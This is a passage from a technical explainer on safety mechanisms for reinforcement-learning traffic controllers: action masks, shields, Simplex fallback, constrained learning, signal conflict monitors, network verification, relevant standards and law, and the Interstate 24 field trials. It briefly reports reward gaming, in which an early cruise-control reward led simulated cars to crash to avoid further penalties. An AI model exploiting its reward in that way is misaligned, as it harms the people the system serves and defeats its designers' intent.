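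Policy-gradient methods use a similar technique. Kwesiga and colleagues gave forbidden phases large negative values in the scores that PPO converts to probabilities, so those phases had almost no chance of being selected. Their agent followed the timing rules even in the unfamiliar traffic where it caused longer delays than actuated control, since masking doesn't ensure that an agent chooses well among the permitted phases.

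Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, compared a mask with a *safety layer*, which checks the agent's choice after it is made and ignores illegal requests. They simulated an eight-phase junction in Lemgo, Germany, and represented the permitted phase changes as a graph. For example, one phase must last at least ten seconds so that pedestrians can finish crossing, and switching between the two roads requires all approaches to be red for a period.

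The table averages the best three of the five PPO agents trained for each design. Its waiting times are the longest waits, averaged over lanes or pedestrian crossings.

| Design | Vehicle wait | Pedestrian wait | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | 62.2 s | 14.1 s | −749 |
| Mask with safety rules | 53.3 s | 18.7 s | −707 |
| Mask with safety and comfort rules | 58.4 s | 14.8 s | −750 |

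All three designs obeyed the safety rules, but the mask made learning easier because the agents had fewer actions to explore. Two of the five agents with a safety layer got stuck at much lower rewards, and the averages exclude them. The first mask also made pedestrians wait longer. The reward weighted each second of pedestrian waiting a quarter as much as a second of vehicle waiting, and these agents earned more by favouring vehicles.

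The comfort rules forbid behaviour that is legal but annoying. An agent sometimes turned one road red, waited through the all-red period and gave the same road green again because new cars had arrived. Forbidding this lowered the total reward by about 6% compared with the first mask. Zhang and colleagues' speed-limit controllers on Interstate 24 also combine a mask with other guards.

### Shields built from written rules

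A designer can write a mask by hand when the rules depend only on the current phase and a timer. Writing one is harder when an action that looks safe now makes an accident unavoidable later. A *shield* is a checker that a program generates from a formal specification, and it accounts for such consequences.

The specification is usually written in *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule that an agent must never choose a certain action three times in a row.

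*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains shielding with the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, while users draw off 0 to 1 litre a second.

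If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, the level can rise by at most 3 × 2 = 6 litres, to 99 litres, before the agent may close it again. If the agent opens it at 94 litres, the tank could fill completely. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though nothing would go wrong in the first second. It also makes sure the valve opens before the level gets too low.

The program finds these limits by treating the problem as a game. One player chooses the valve setting, and the other chooses the worst inflow and outflow that the model allows. The program finds the states from which the first player can always obey the safety rules, and the shield allows only actions that keep the system in those states. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and generating the shield took less than a second.

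The guarantee depends on the model of the surroundings. If a pressure surge let in 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102. The model can be coarse and leave out the energy use that the agent is learning about, but it has to cover every inflow that can occur. A shield for a car would similarly need correct limits on how hard other cars can brake.

A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions, acting as an automatically generated mask, or replace unsafe actions after the agent chooses them. The second kind works with a policy that is already trained. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes such shields as treating the policy as a black box and intervening only when it would break the specification. If the rules change, only the shield has to be replaced.

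Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields with DQN in two simulated tasks. In one, a car had to drive clockwise around a block by choosing among eight headings, and the shield kept it from hitting the walls. The unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before it ran out of oxygen. The shield prevented all violations of this rule without changing the agent's performance.

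The Seaquest shield read the oxygen level and the submarine's depth directly from the emulator, whereas the agent had only the screen. On a road, a shield would depend on sensors, so a late or false measurement could cause errors in both the shield and the policy.

Designers who replace unsafe actions must also decide what the agent should learn from them. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) compared training an agent only on the safe replacement with training it on its own unsafe choice plus a penalty. They tested both on a simulated inverted pendulum, using the policy-gradient method TRPO and the actor-critic method DDPG.

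After a million training steps, the researchers tested the policies from 1,000 random starting positions without replacing any actions. Policies trained with replacements made an unsafe choice in every test, while those trained with penalties made none. A policy trained only on corrected actions never learns that its original choices were unsafe. Penalties still don't guarantee safety. Nageshrao and colleagues point out that a trained network only approximates the Q-values and may occasionally choose an unsafe action, so the checker has to stay on.

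### Handing control to a simpler controller

The *Simplex* architecture pairs a high-performance controller whose safety is unproven with a simple one that engineers have proved safe. A *decision module* watches the system and switches to the simple controller when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a single fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

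The switch has to happen before the danger becomes unavoidable. Phan and colleagues use a robot vehicle whose backup controller simply brakes as hard as possible. Its braking distance is

speed² / (2 × maximum deceleration)

The backup controller can prevent a collision as long as the vehicle's stopping distance is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. A state is *recoverable* if this condition holds. The decision module switches to the backup when the learned controller's next action would lead to an unrecoverable state.

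Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², which gives it a braking distance of 40 metres. It is 42.5 metres from an obstacle, and the decision module checks an action every 0.1 seconds.

| Proposed action | Distance after 0.1 s | Braking distance after 0.1 s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 40.5 m | 40.0 m | Allow |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 40.5 m | 40.8 m | Switch to backup |

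A test that needs less computation skips the prediction and adds a safety margin to the braking distance. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes how to calculate this margin from the fastest possible change in one time step. Here the margin would be about 2.8 metres, so the backup would take over at 42.5 metres even if the learned controller would have held the car's speed. The car would be safe but would brake earlier than necessary.

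*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off more generally. Conditions that engineers calculate in advance are quick to check but can be too cautious. Detailed checks during operation give the learned controller more freedom, but they may not finish in time on a small computer.

A late switch can be dangerous. If the car in the example holds its speed for one step, it is 40.5 metres from the obstacle and can stop with half a metre to spare. If the switch comes 0.3 seconds late, the car travels another 6 metres first, which leaves only 34.5 metres, and it hits the obstacle at about 7.4 m/s (27 km/h). An old measurement or a slow brake would have the same effect. So would a wet road that the designers had not allowed for, because a car braking at 4 m/s² would need 50 metres to stop.

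*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex is safe only if the decision module and the backup controller run in every control cycle. The original design protects against errors in the complex controller, but not against an operating-system fault that stops those two components.

In the traditional design, once the backup controller takes over, it stays in charge permanently. Phan and colleagues let the learned controller return once a simulation shows that it would not trigger another switch soon, or once the system is far enough from danger. While the backup is in charge, their program retrains the learned controller on the actions it would have taken. Their design assumes that both controllers receive the full state of the system, which a car with a blocked view does not have.

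Fallback is easier for a traffic signal than for a car. An ordinary actuated program can take over at the next permitted phase change, and a late switch usually causes longer queues rather than a collision. But the operator has to choose a trigger, such as a broken detector or a car that has waited more than three minutes. If the trigger relies on the same broken detector as the policy, it may never fire.

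### Limits on average cost

*Constrained learning* puts a safety goal into training. The designer defines a cost alongside the reward, such as the number of times a car brakes hard, and the program looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose

expected total cost ≤ limit

A common method is to train the agent on reward − λ × cost and to adjust λ after each round, much as Andam and colleagues did for robustness:

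new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − limit), but never below 0

If the policy averages three hard brakes per trip and the limit is one, the penalty weight λ keeps rising until the average falls to one. The designer can therefore set the limit in meaningful units, such as hard brakes per trip, instead of guessing the right penalty. The policy can exceed the limit many times before λ settles, so this kind of training should be done in a simulator.

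The limit applies to the average, not to any single run. A policy that brakes hard once on every trip averages one hard-braking event per trip, and so does a policy that drives 99 trips without any and brakes hard 100 times on the next. An average of one allows up to a tenth of trips to have ten or more such events. If the limit is on collisions, even one per 10,000 trips still permits some.

A constrained policy suits goals for averages, such as a sensor's energy use or the typical wait at a pedestrian crossing. A minimum green time must hold in every cycle, so it belongs in an action mask. The average holds only for the traffic in which it was measured, so a constrained policy can exceed its limit when demand changes.

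### The monitor in the signal cabinet

Some safeguards act directly on the equipment, such as the reflex that limits motor current in the Physical Atari robot. American traffic signal cabinets contain a separate device that detects conflicting greens, known as a *conflict monitor* or *malfunction management unit*.

A mask cannot replace the signal monitor because some dangerous signals do not come from the program that chooses phases. The patent *Methods and apparatus for an improved signal monitor* lists faulty load switches, wrong wiring and improper supply voltages among the causes. A load switch turns the power to the lamps on and off, so if one sticks, a light can stay green after the controller commands red.

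The monitor therefore measures the voltage at the terminals that feed the lamps and doesn't rely on the controller's commands. The State of Connecticut specifies when it has to react:

| Condition | Must not trigger | Must trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting signals on together | Under 200 milliseconds | At 450 milliseconds |
| A signal with no light on | Under 700 milliseconds | Over 1,000 milliseconds |

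If an overlap's length falls between the two limits, the monitor may or may not trigger. The lower limit keeps very brief overlaps from shutting down the junction. A car at 50 km/h travels about 6 metres in 450 milliseconds.

Technicians set which signals the monitor allows on together by soldering wires onto a circuit card. No policy can change this card, but the wiring may still be wrong. Washington State's transport department has a procedure for testing the monitor outside its cabinet with a device that simulates conflicting signals and voltage failures (WSDOT, 2024).

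When the monitor detects a conflict, it switches the junction to flashing lights until someone resets the monitor. A power cut does not clear the fault. Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires the flashing to continue even if someone removes the controller, the monitor or both. Green lights normally go dark in this mode. The Texas transport department's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for flashing red on all approaches, so every driver has to stop.

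A learned policy can still fail in many ways with the monitor in place. The monitor does not count cars, so it will not react if two of them wait on a side street for an hour while the main road stays green. It also will not react if the policy sends cars into a road that is already full, or makes pedestrians wait so long that they cross on red. A policy with no mask could repeatedly select conflicting greens. The monitor would prevent most of the danger, but the junction would flash red until a technician arrived.

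### Proving properties of a network

Engineers can also check the policy network itself. *Formal verification* means proving that a network has a certain property for every input in a range, including inputs that were never tested. For a traffic signal, the property might be that the side street gets the green whenever 10 to 20 cars are waiting there and no more than 5 are waiting on the main road.

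A toy network shows how a solver checks this. Let s be the side-street queue and m the main-road queue. The network has two hidden units, which replace negative numbers with zero as DQN's do:

h₁ = max(0, s − m − 2)

h₂ = max(0, m − 3)

The side street's Q-value minus the main road's is h₁ − 2h₂ − 1. The property holds if this difference is always positive, so the solver looks for a case where it is zero or negative.

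Within the given range, s − m − 2 is at least 3, so h₁ is never cut off at zero. That leaves two cases:

1. If m is 3 or less, h₂ is zero and the difference is s − m − 3. It is at least 4, so the property holds.
2. If m is more than 3, the difference is s − 3m + 3. With 10 cars on the side street and 5 on the main road, it is −2, so the main road gets the green.

The solver reports the second result as a *counterexample*. The designer can retrain the network and run the check again. Random tests might have missed the problem, because the network is correct in most of the range.

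Each hidden unit can double the number of cases. A network with 200 such units, as many hidden units as the Ford highway agent has, could have 2²⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁶⁰. Solvers rule out most of them by calculating bounds, as with h₁ above, but large networks can still take too long to check. In a well-known early success, presented in 2017, Katz and colleagues used their solver, Reluplex, to check networks with 300 hidden units from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Solvers have since handled much larger image networks, but usually only for tiny changes to a single picture, which leave far fewer cases than a range of traffic conditions.

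Networked systems are good candidates for formal verification because their policies often have few inputs with clear meanings. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues checked policies for internet congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling. They proved that the policies met some basic requirements and found specific situations in which the policies broke others.

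A proof about a single decision does not show what happens over time. To prove that no car ever waits more than three minutes, a solver would also need a model of how traffic responds to each green light, and that model would have the same weakness as a shield's. Like a road test, a proof covers only one set of weights, but repeating it after an update may take minutes or hours instead of months, so verification suits a policy that changes often. Verification can also reduce a shield's work, because the shield then needs to check actions only for inputs the proof does not cover.

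### What standards and EU law ask for

Two international standards for road vehicles are relevant to learned driving policies. ISO 26262 covers electronic faults, while ISO 21448, from 2022, covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns dangers that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a DQN may pull out in front of a car because its training contained too few blocked junctions, even though its hardware and software work as designed. Under this standard, developers look for situations that cause such behaviour, reduce the risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

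ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, control the data used to develop it, give a reasoned argument that it is safe enough, and monitor it after release. The specification doesn't prescribe an algorithm or require a mask or a shield. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

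The EU AI Act is binding and lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic as a high-risk use. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, and the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives the reason as allowing time for the necessary standards and support. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from a law firm, lists the new dates:

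| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, including road-traffic safety components | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |
| AI intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A listed system on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its developer substantially changes it afterwards. The 2030 deadline matters for traffic signals because public authorities usually run them. Most of the Act's high-risk duties apply to cars only through the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles.

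The 2026 changes also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to Orrick, the term now covers AI meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and AI whose failure would endanger people, but not AI meant only to improve performance or efficiency. A policy that lowers speed limits to warn drivers of a queue would probably count, while one that only shortens queues by choosing among legal phases might not, if its failure could not endanger anyone. A developer could show this more easily for a signal with a mask and a conflict monitor than for one that relied on the network to keep greens long enough for pedestrians to cross.

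## Field trials on Interstate 24

Since 8 March 2024, a learned policy has chosen the speed limits on 17 miles (27 km) of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. In November 2022, researchers had tested learned cruise control on the same motorway, using 100 cars to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Both projects trained their policies with policy-gradient methods rather than deep Q-learning, using MAPPO for the speed limits and PPO for the cruise control.

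Like the 2015 DQN, both policies are neural networks trained by trial and error in a simulator to maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Their training used no Q-values, replay memory or target network.

### Speed limits that warn of a queue

Interstate 24 carries about 160,000 vehicles a day, and rush-hour traffic into Nashville regularly stops and starts. Signs on 67 gantries, about half a mile apart, lower the speed limit to warn drivers of slow traffic ahead. Zhang and colleagues made each gantry's controller an agent. All the agents use the same network, and every 30 seconds each one observes five numbers:

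- the traffic speed at its own radar sensor, usually just downstream of the sign
- the occupancy there, which is the share of time that vehicles are in front of the sensor
- the traffic speed at the next sign upstream
- the occupancy at the next sign upstream
- the limit that the next sign downstream intends to show

The speeds and occupancies are averages over 90 seconds. The agent uses these five numbers to choose a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph (48 to 113 km/h). A DQN could also handle a problem this small, but the researchers preferred MAPPO because it trains stably and has few settings to tune.

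The reward is a weighted sum of three terms. The *adaptability* term penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The *safety* term encourages limits that step down smoothly towards the end of a queue, and the *mobility* term encourages high limits when traffic allows. Without the mobility term, an agent could avoid the congestion penalty by showing 30 mph all day.

Eight agents trained on a simulated seven-mile stretch of road leading to a busy on-ramp. In the first hour of each run, 1,850 vehicles per lane entered and a queue formed. In the second hour, the flow halved and the queue shrank. Only 5% of the simulated drivers deliberately obeyed the signs, though they also slowed the cars behind them.

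Zhang and colleagues then applied the same policy, without retraining, to 34 agents in a simulation of the full westbound route. Traffic moved better and speeds varied less than under the rule-based algorithm first deployed on the road.

The next step was an *open-loop* test, in which the policy received live radar data but did not control the signs. Such a test can expose implausible choices without risk to drivers, but it cannot show how drivers would respond. The researchers adjusted the rules around the policy until its behaviour satisfied them, then connected it to the signs.

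### The mask and the guards

American rules for road signs allow the limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next as drivers approach slow traffic. The safety term encourages this but cannot guarantee it, so an action mask enforces it. The agents choose in turn, starting with the one furthest downstream. If the next sign downstream shows 40 mph, only 30, 40 and 50 remain. With invented probabilities, the mask works like this:

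| Limit | Policy's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 5% | Yes | 12.5% |
| 40 mph | 10% | Yes | 25% |
| 50 mph | 25% | Yes | 62.5% |
| 60 mph | 40% | No | 0% |
| 70 mph | 20% | No | 0% |

The mask also limits the speeds shown on upstream signs, whatever the network outputs. If one sign shows 30 mph, the three signs before it can show at most 40, 50 and 60 mph, counting back from it, so drivers meet a lowered limit at least a mile and a half earlier. The rule does not restrict increases, so a sign showing 30 mph can be followed directly by one showing 70.

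Three further guards can change the limit after the policy has chosen it:

| Guard | Example | Sign shows |
|---|---|---|
| Speed matching | Policy picks 30, traffic is moving at 43 mph, next sign shows 50 | 50 |
| Speed matching | Policy picks 30, traffic is moving at 43 mph, next sign shows 30 | 40 |
| Speed matching | Policy picks 70, occupancy is high, traffic is moving at 34 mph | 40 |
| Maximum limit | Policy picks 70 where the legal maximum is 55 | 55 |
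| Bounce correction | Policy picks 60 between signs showing 30 and 50 | 50 |

The traffic management centre wants limits it can easily explain to drivers, so the speed-matching guard rounds the measured speed up to the next multiple of 10. When the policy picks 30 mph, the guard also keeps the result within 10 mph of the next sign. The maximum-limit guard covers stretches with a legal limit of 55 or 65 mph and temporary limits that operators set for roadworks.

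A *bounce* is a single sign with a higher limit than both its neighbours, which would make drivers speed up and slow down again within a mile. The program lowers that sign's limit to the higher of the two neighbouring limits. The first account of the system, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives the lower of the two instead, which would make the sign in the example show 30. Either version removes the bounce. The traffic centre's software then checks all the limits again before the signs display them.

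The signs on Interstate 24 have to stay close to the speed that traffic is already doing, so they mainly warn drivers and cannot hold traffic back to dissolve a jam. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) describes a field test on the Dutch A12 motorway, published in 2010, in which signs slowed free-flowing traffic so that fewer cars reached a jam and it could dissolve. The test's model-based algorithm resolved nearly 80% of the waves it acted on, but the lowered limits sometimes set off new ones.

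### How often the policy's choice stood

The system makes a decision for each of 67 signs every 30 seconds. That is 192,960 decisions a day, or 35.5 million in the 184 days from 8 March to 8 September 2024. The researchers' records for that period contain 34.0 million, which is short by about eight days of decisions.

Signs reportedly displayed the policy's chosen speed limit unchanged up to 98% of the time. This figure excludes the six signs in each direction with a legal maximum below 70 mph, where the policy's choice of 70 mph must be corrected whenever traffic is light.

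| Share of choices left unchanged | Westbound, all day | Westbound, peak | Eastbound, all day | Eastbound, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signs | 81.3% | 78.4% | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum | 98.4% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

The peak-hour figures are more informative, because the road is clear for much of the day and 70 mph is the obvious choice. In the eastbound peak, speed matching alone overrode nearly 12% of choices at signs with a 70 mph maximum. None of these figures include the mask's effect as an override, so a choice can count as the policy's own even if the mask removed the limit the network would otherwise have chosen.

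### Better warnings than the old algorithm

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned policy with the latest version of the rule-based algorithm it had replaced, which posts limits that reflect the current traffic speed. They looked at places where a car would drop below 30 mph before reaching the next sign, and counted a success if the sign it had just passed showed 30. The learned policy succeeded in 88.6% of cases and the rule-based algorithm in 74.4%. The reported 14% improvement is the difference in percentage points. False warnings were rare with both, at 1.6% and 1.7%.

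The comparison is fairly strong because both algorithms received the same radar data on the same 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, and the researchers scored both against detailed speeds from 276 roadside cameras. But it covers only seven westbound signs, and the old algorithm ran in the background while the learned policy controlled them.

The cameras also showed that a system's own sensors can overstate its performance. The learned policy appeared to succeed 98.0% of the time when scored against the radar data it used as input, but 88.6% of the time when scored against the camera data. When the researchers fed the policy camera data instead of radar data, its success rate rose to 94.0%, a gain more than a third as large as the gain from replacing the algorithm.

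The reported 75% improvement is in response time to congestion from crashes and other unexpected events. Researchers marked the start of 546 such events by hand. The old algorithm typically responded after 2.15 minutes, and the learned policy in under a minute. A 75% reduction would put the policy's average at about 32 seconds, roughly one decision interval. Reports took more than nine minutes on average to reach the traffic centre's database. Some staff now check the cameras for a crash when they see an unexpectedly lowered speed limit. Part of the comparison between the algorithms comes from the open-loop period before March 2024.

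### The 26% fall in crashes

Zhang and colleagues also report that the speed-limit system cut the crash rate by 26%, which they describe as preliminary. This figure does not isolate the effect of the learned policy, because it compares the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 with the year after. The signs started under the rule-based algorithm, and the learned policy controlled them for only about three and a half months of the second year. The researchers pooled the periods under the two algorithms to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects.

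| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the nearest sign showed a lowered limit, or would have | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| While it showed the normal limit, or would have | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The total number of crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%. The 26% equals the gap between −14% and +12%, not any single change, so the researchers may have used the rise under normal limits to estimate what would have happened without the system.

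That reasoning depends on sorting the crashes correctly. No lowered limits were posted in the year before the launch, so the researchers ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when it would have shown them. If this method put about three crashes a month in the wrong group, the errors could produce the whole pattern. Chance could also explain it. The first row amounts to roughly 221 crashes in one year and 190 in the next, and two such totals typically differ by about 20 through random variation alone.

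The fall in secondary crashes, which happen in the congestion behind an earlier crash, is harder to attribute to chance because it is so large. Early warnings could plausibly prevent these crashes. But this result also covers the signs under both algorithms, and signs that use no learning have had similar benefits elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which injury crashes fell by 18% after variable speed limits were introduced.

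A longer crash evaluation was under way when the researchers published these results. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) later used recorded traffic from a 5.6 km stretch of the same road to calculate that ideal speed limits could remove at most 58.5% of delay. This theoretical limit assumes that signs are free to slow traffic in advance, and it does not evaluate the policy now in use.

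### A hundred cars against stop-and-go waves

Cars can slow down early even where signs may not show a lower speed. A stop-and-go wave is a queue that moves backwards through traffic, at 10 to 20 km/h according to He and colleagues. A car can absorb part of the wave by leaving a larger gap ahead, as Jiang and colleagues' agent did in simulation.

Damping traffic waves does not require learning. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe an earlier experiment in which people drove around a circular track until waves formed. When one car switched to a hand-written rule called FollowerStopper, the variation in speed fell by 50% to 80% and fuel consumption by 20% to 40%. On an open motorway, though, drivers can change lanes into the gap in front of the controlled car, and new waves keep arriving from ahead.

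CIRCLES, a consortium of universities and carmakers, ran the 2022 test. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe its two-layer control system in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*. A central program, the Speed Planner, used conventional methods to estimate traffic conditions and set target speeds, which it sent to the cars over the mobile network. A controller in each car then adjusted the speed, while a human driver steered.

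The planner relied partly on commercial data that gave average speeds for half-mile segments and arrived about three minutes late. A traffic wave travels 0.5 to 1 km in that time, so it could have moved into the next segment by the time the data arrived. The test cars reported their own speeds every second with almost no delay, but only for their own locations.

### Training on recorded drives

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) used a single-lane simulator instead of building a full simulation of the motorway. The first car repeats speeds recorded by a real car on Interstate 24. The learning car and 24 simulated human drivers follow it, and the simulated drivers brake and accelerate in a way that makes traffic waves grow. The researchers trained the policy on four recordings that contained waves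 and tested it on six others.

The policy observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead, the gap between them and the planner's targets. It outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². The reward is

−0.06 × (average fuel use) − 0.02 × (acceleration)² − 0.6 if the gap is too small or too large − 0.005 × (gap in seconds)

where the average covers the learning car and the 24 behind it. The last term applies only when the gap exceeds 10 metres and the car is moving.

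Jang and colleagues needed several attempts to arrive at such a reward. The first version penalised only the car's own fuel use and acceleration, and they report that simulated cars crashed to avoid further penalties. The crashes stopped in the third version, which counted the fuel used by the cars behind and looked further ahead. The resulting policy kept the largest gap the rules allowed, so the researchers added a small penalty for the gap.

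Two fixed rules also surround the policy. One makes the car accelerate if the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds, whichever is longer. The other brakes at 3 m/s² if a cautious estimate of the time to a collision drops to six seconds:

gap / (1.133 × own speed + 1 − speed of the car ahead)

When both cars are driving at 30 m/s, the true closing speed is zero, but the formula uses 5 m/s, so the car behind brakes if the gap is 30 metres or less.

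The researchers tested the policy in a line of 200 vehicles, 4% of which it controlled. The table shows the increase in miles per gallon for the whole line.

| Recording | Without lane changes | With lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (free-flowing) | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 (many stop-and-go waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% |

Lichtlé and colleagues summarise this as fuel savings of over 15% on trajectories with many stop-and-go waves. With lane changes, only one recording reached that level. The fuel saving is also slightly smaller than the gain in miles per gallon, because a car that goes 15.4% further per gallon uses 13.3% less fuel for the same trip. Removing the planner's targets still left a gain of 16.9% on recording 6 with no lane changes, so most of the benefit came from observing the car ahead.

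### The controller that went on the road

The main fleet ran a different controller, also trained with PPO. It chose a speed setting and one of three following gaps (roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds) for the car's adaptive cruise control, which then did the accelerating and braking. Using the cruise control limited what the policy could do, but it kept the manufacturer's safety functions in place and worked on many more cars. The policy no longer received the distance to the car ahead, only whether there was one within about 80 metres.

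The combined policy used one network for speeds below 60 mph and another for higher speeds. The low-speed network saved more fuel in heavy traffic, but in simulated free-flowing traffic it cut the average speed by more than a quarter. The researchers compared the combined policy with several versions of Microaccel, a rival controller. In simulated stop-and-go traffic, the policy raised fuel economy from 37.9 miles per gallon to 46.0 or 49.2, depending on the planner, while the best version of Microaccel reached 44.6. At a simulated bottleneck, Microaccel did slightly better, with 35.3 miles per gallon against 34.6. In a congested scenario based on Interstate 24 data, the policy raised fuel economy by 9.1% when it controlled 4% of the cars.

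Test drivers' complaints led to one more rule. The speed setting had to stay between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. If the car had averaged 40 mph, for example, a requested setting of 60 mph became 45 mph.

| Day in November 2022 | Cars | Recorded problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 | More than 80 with ordinary cruise control, 5 with the learned controller | Planner sent default values, delays in changing settings |
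| Tuesday 15 | 8 with the learned controller, main fleet off the road because of weather | None listed |
| Wednesday 16 | More than 80 with the learned controller | Planner offline for about 10 minutes, some eastbound positions taken for westbound |
| Thursday 17 | More than 80 with the learned controller | Planner slow or not responding |
| Friday 18 | 100 with the learned controller | None listed |

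The controller was meant to work only westbound, towards the morning congestion. At first it determined direction by checking whether the car's latitude was increasing, which failed when cars stood still and the GPS reading drifted. The researchers replaced this check with a comparison against a map of the road. The count of 100 Nissans on Friday is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' description of 100 vehicles of three makes. Some Toyotas ran a different controller.

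### What the cameras recorded

Nobody can know how traffic would have flowed on those mornings without the test cars. Jang and colleagues considered comparisons between days unreliable because traffic varies too much. They show that speeds were less sharply divided between fast and slow on Friday than on Tuesday, but Tuesday also had bad weather.

The main analysis compares vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active test car, using camera data from Wednesday to Friday between 7 and 9 a.m. Close behind a test car, speeds varied less and estimated fuel consumption was lower. In Friday's slower traffic, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 10.23 within 300 metres of a test car, 29% lower than the 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres.

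Those results fit the idea that the cars smoothed traffic, but vehicles close behind a test car also drove more slowly on average, which complicates the fuel result. The researchers used a model to estimate fuel consumption over time from speed and acceleration, and a slower car can burn less fuel per second but more per kilometre. For example, a hypothetical car that burns 1 gram per second at 20 m/s uses 50 grams per kilometre. If it burns 0.95 grams per second at 18 m/s, it uses about 53 grams per kilometre. Vehicles far from any test car may also have been in different lanes or in a different phase of the rush hour.

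*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (brainai-pro, 2025), a summary of a blog post by the Berkeley researchers, gives a higher estimate of 15% to 20% for the energy savings around the controlled cars. Like any estimate from this test, it lacks the same comparison, and it applies only to traffic near those cars. The cars made up about 1% of the data points that the cameras recorded that week, counting both directions and quieter hours.

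Another experiment that week used a single car with a hand-designed feedback controller. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* that the car reduced speed oscillations in dense traffic while driving in one of the four lanes. The learned controller did better than Microaccel in some simulations, but the road data do not establish that learning smoothed traffic better than a well-designed rule.
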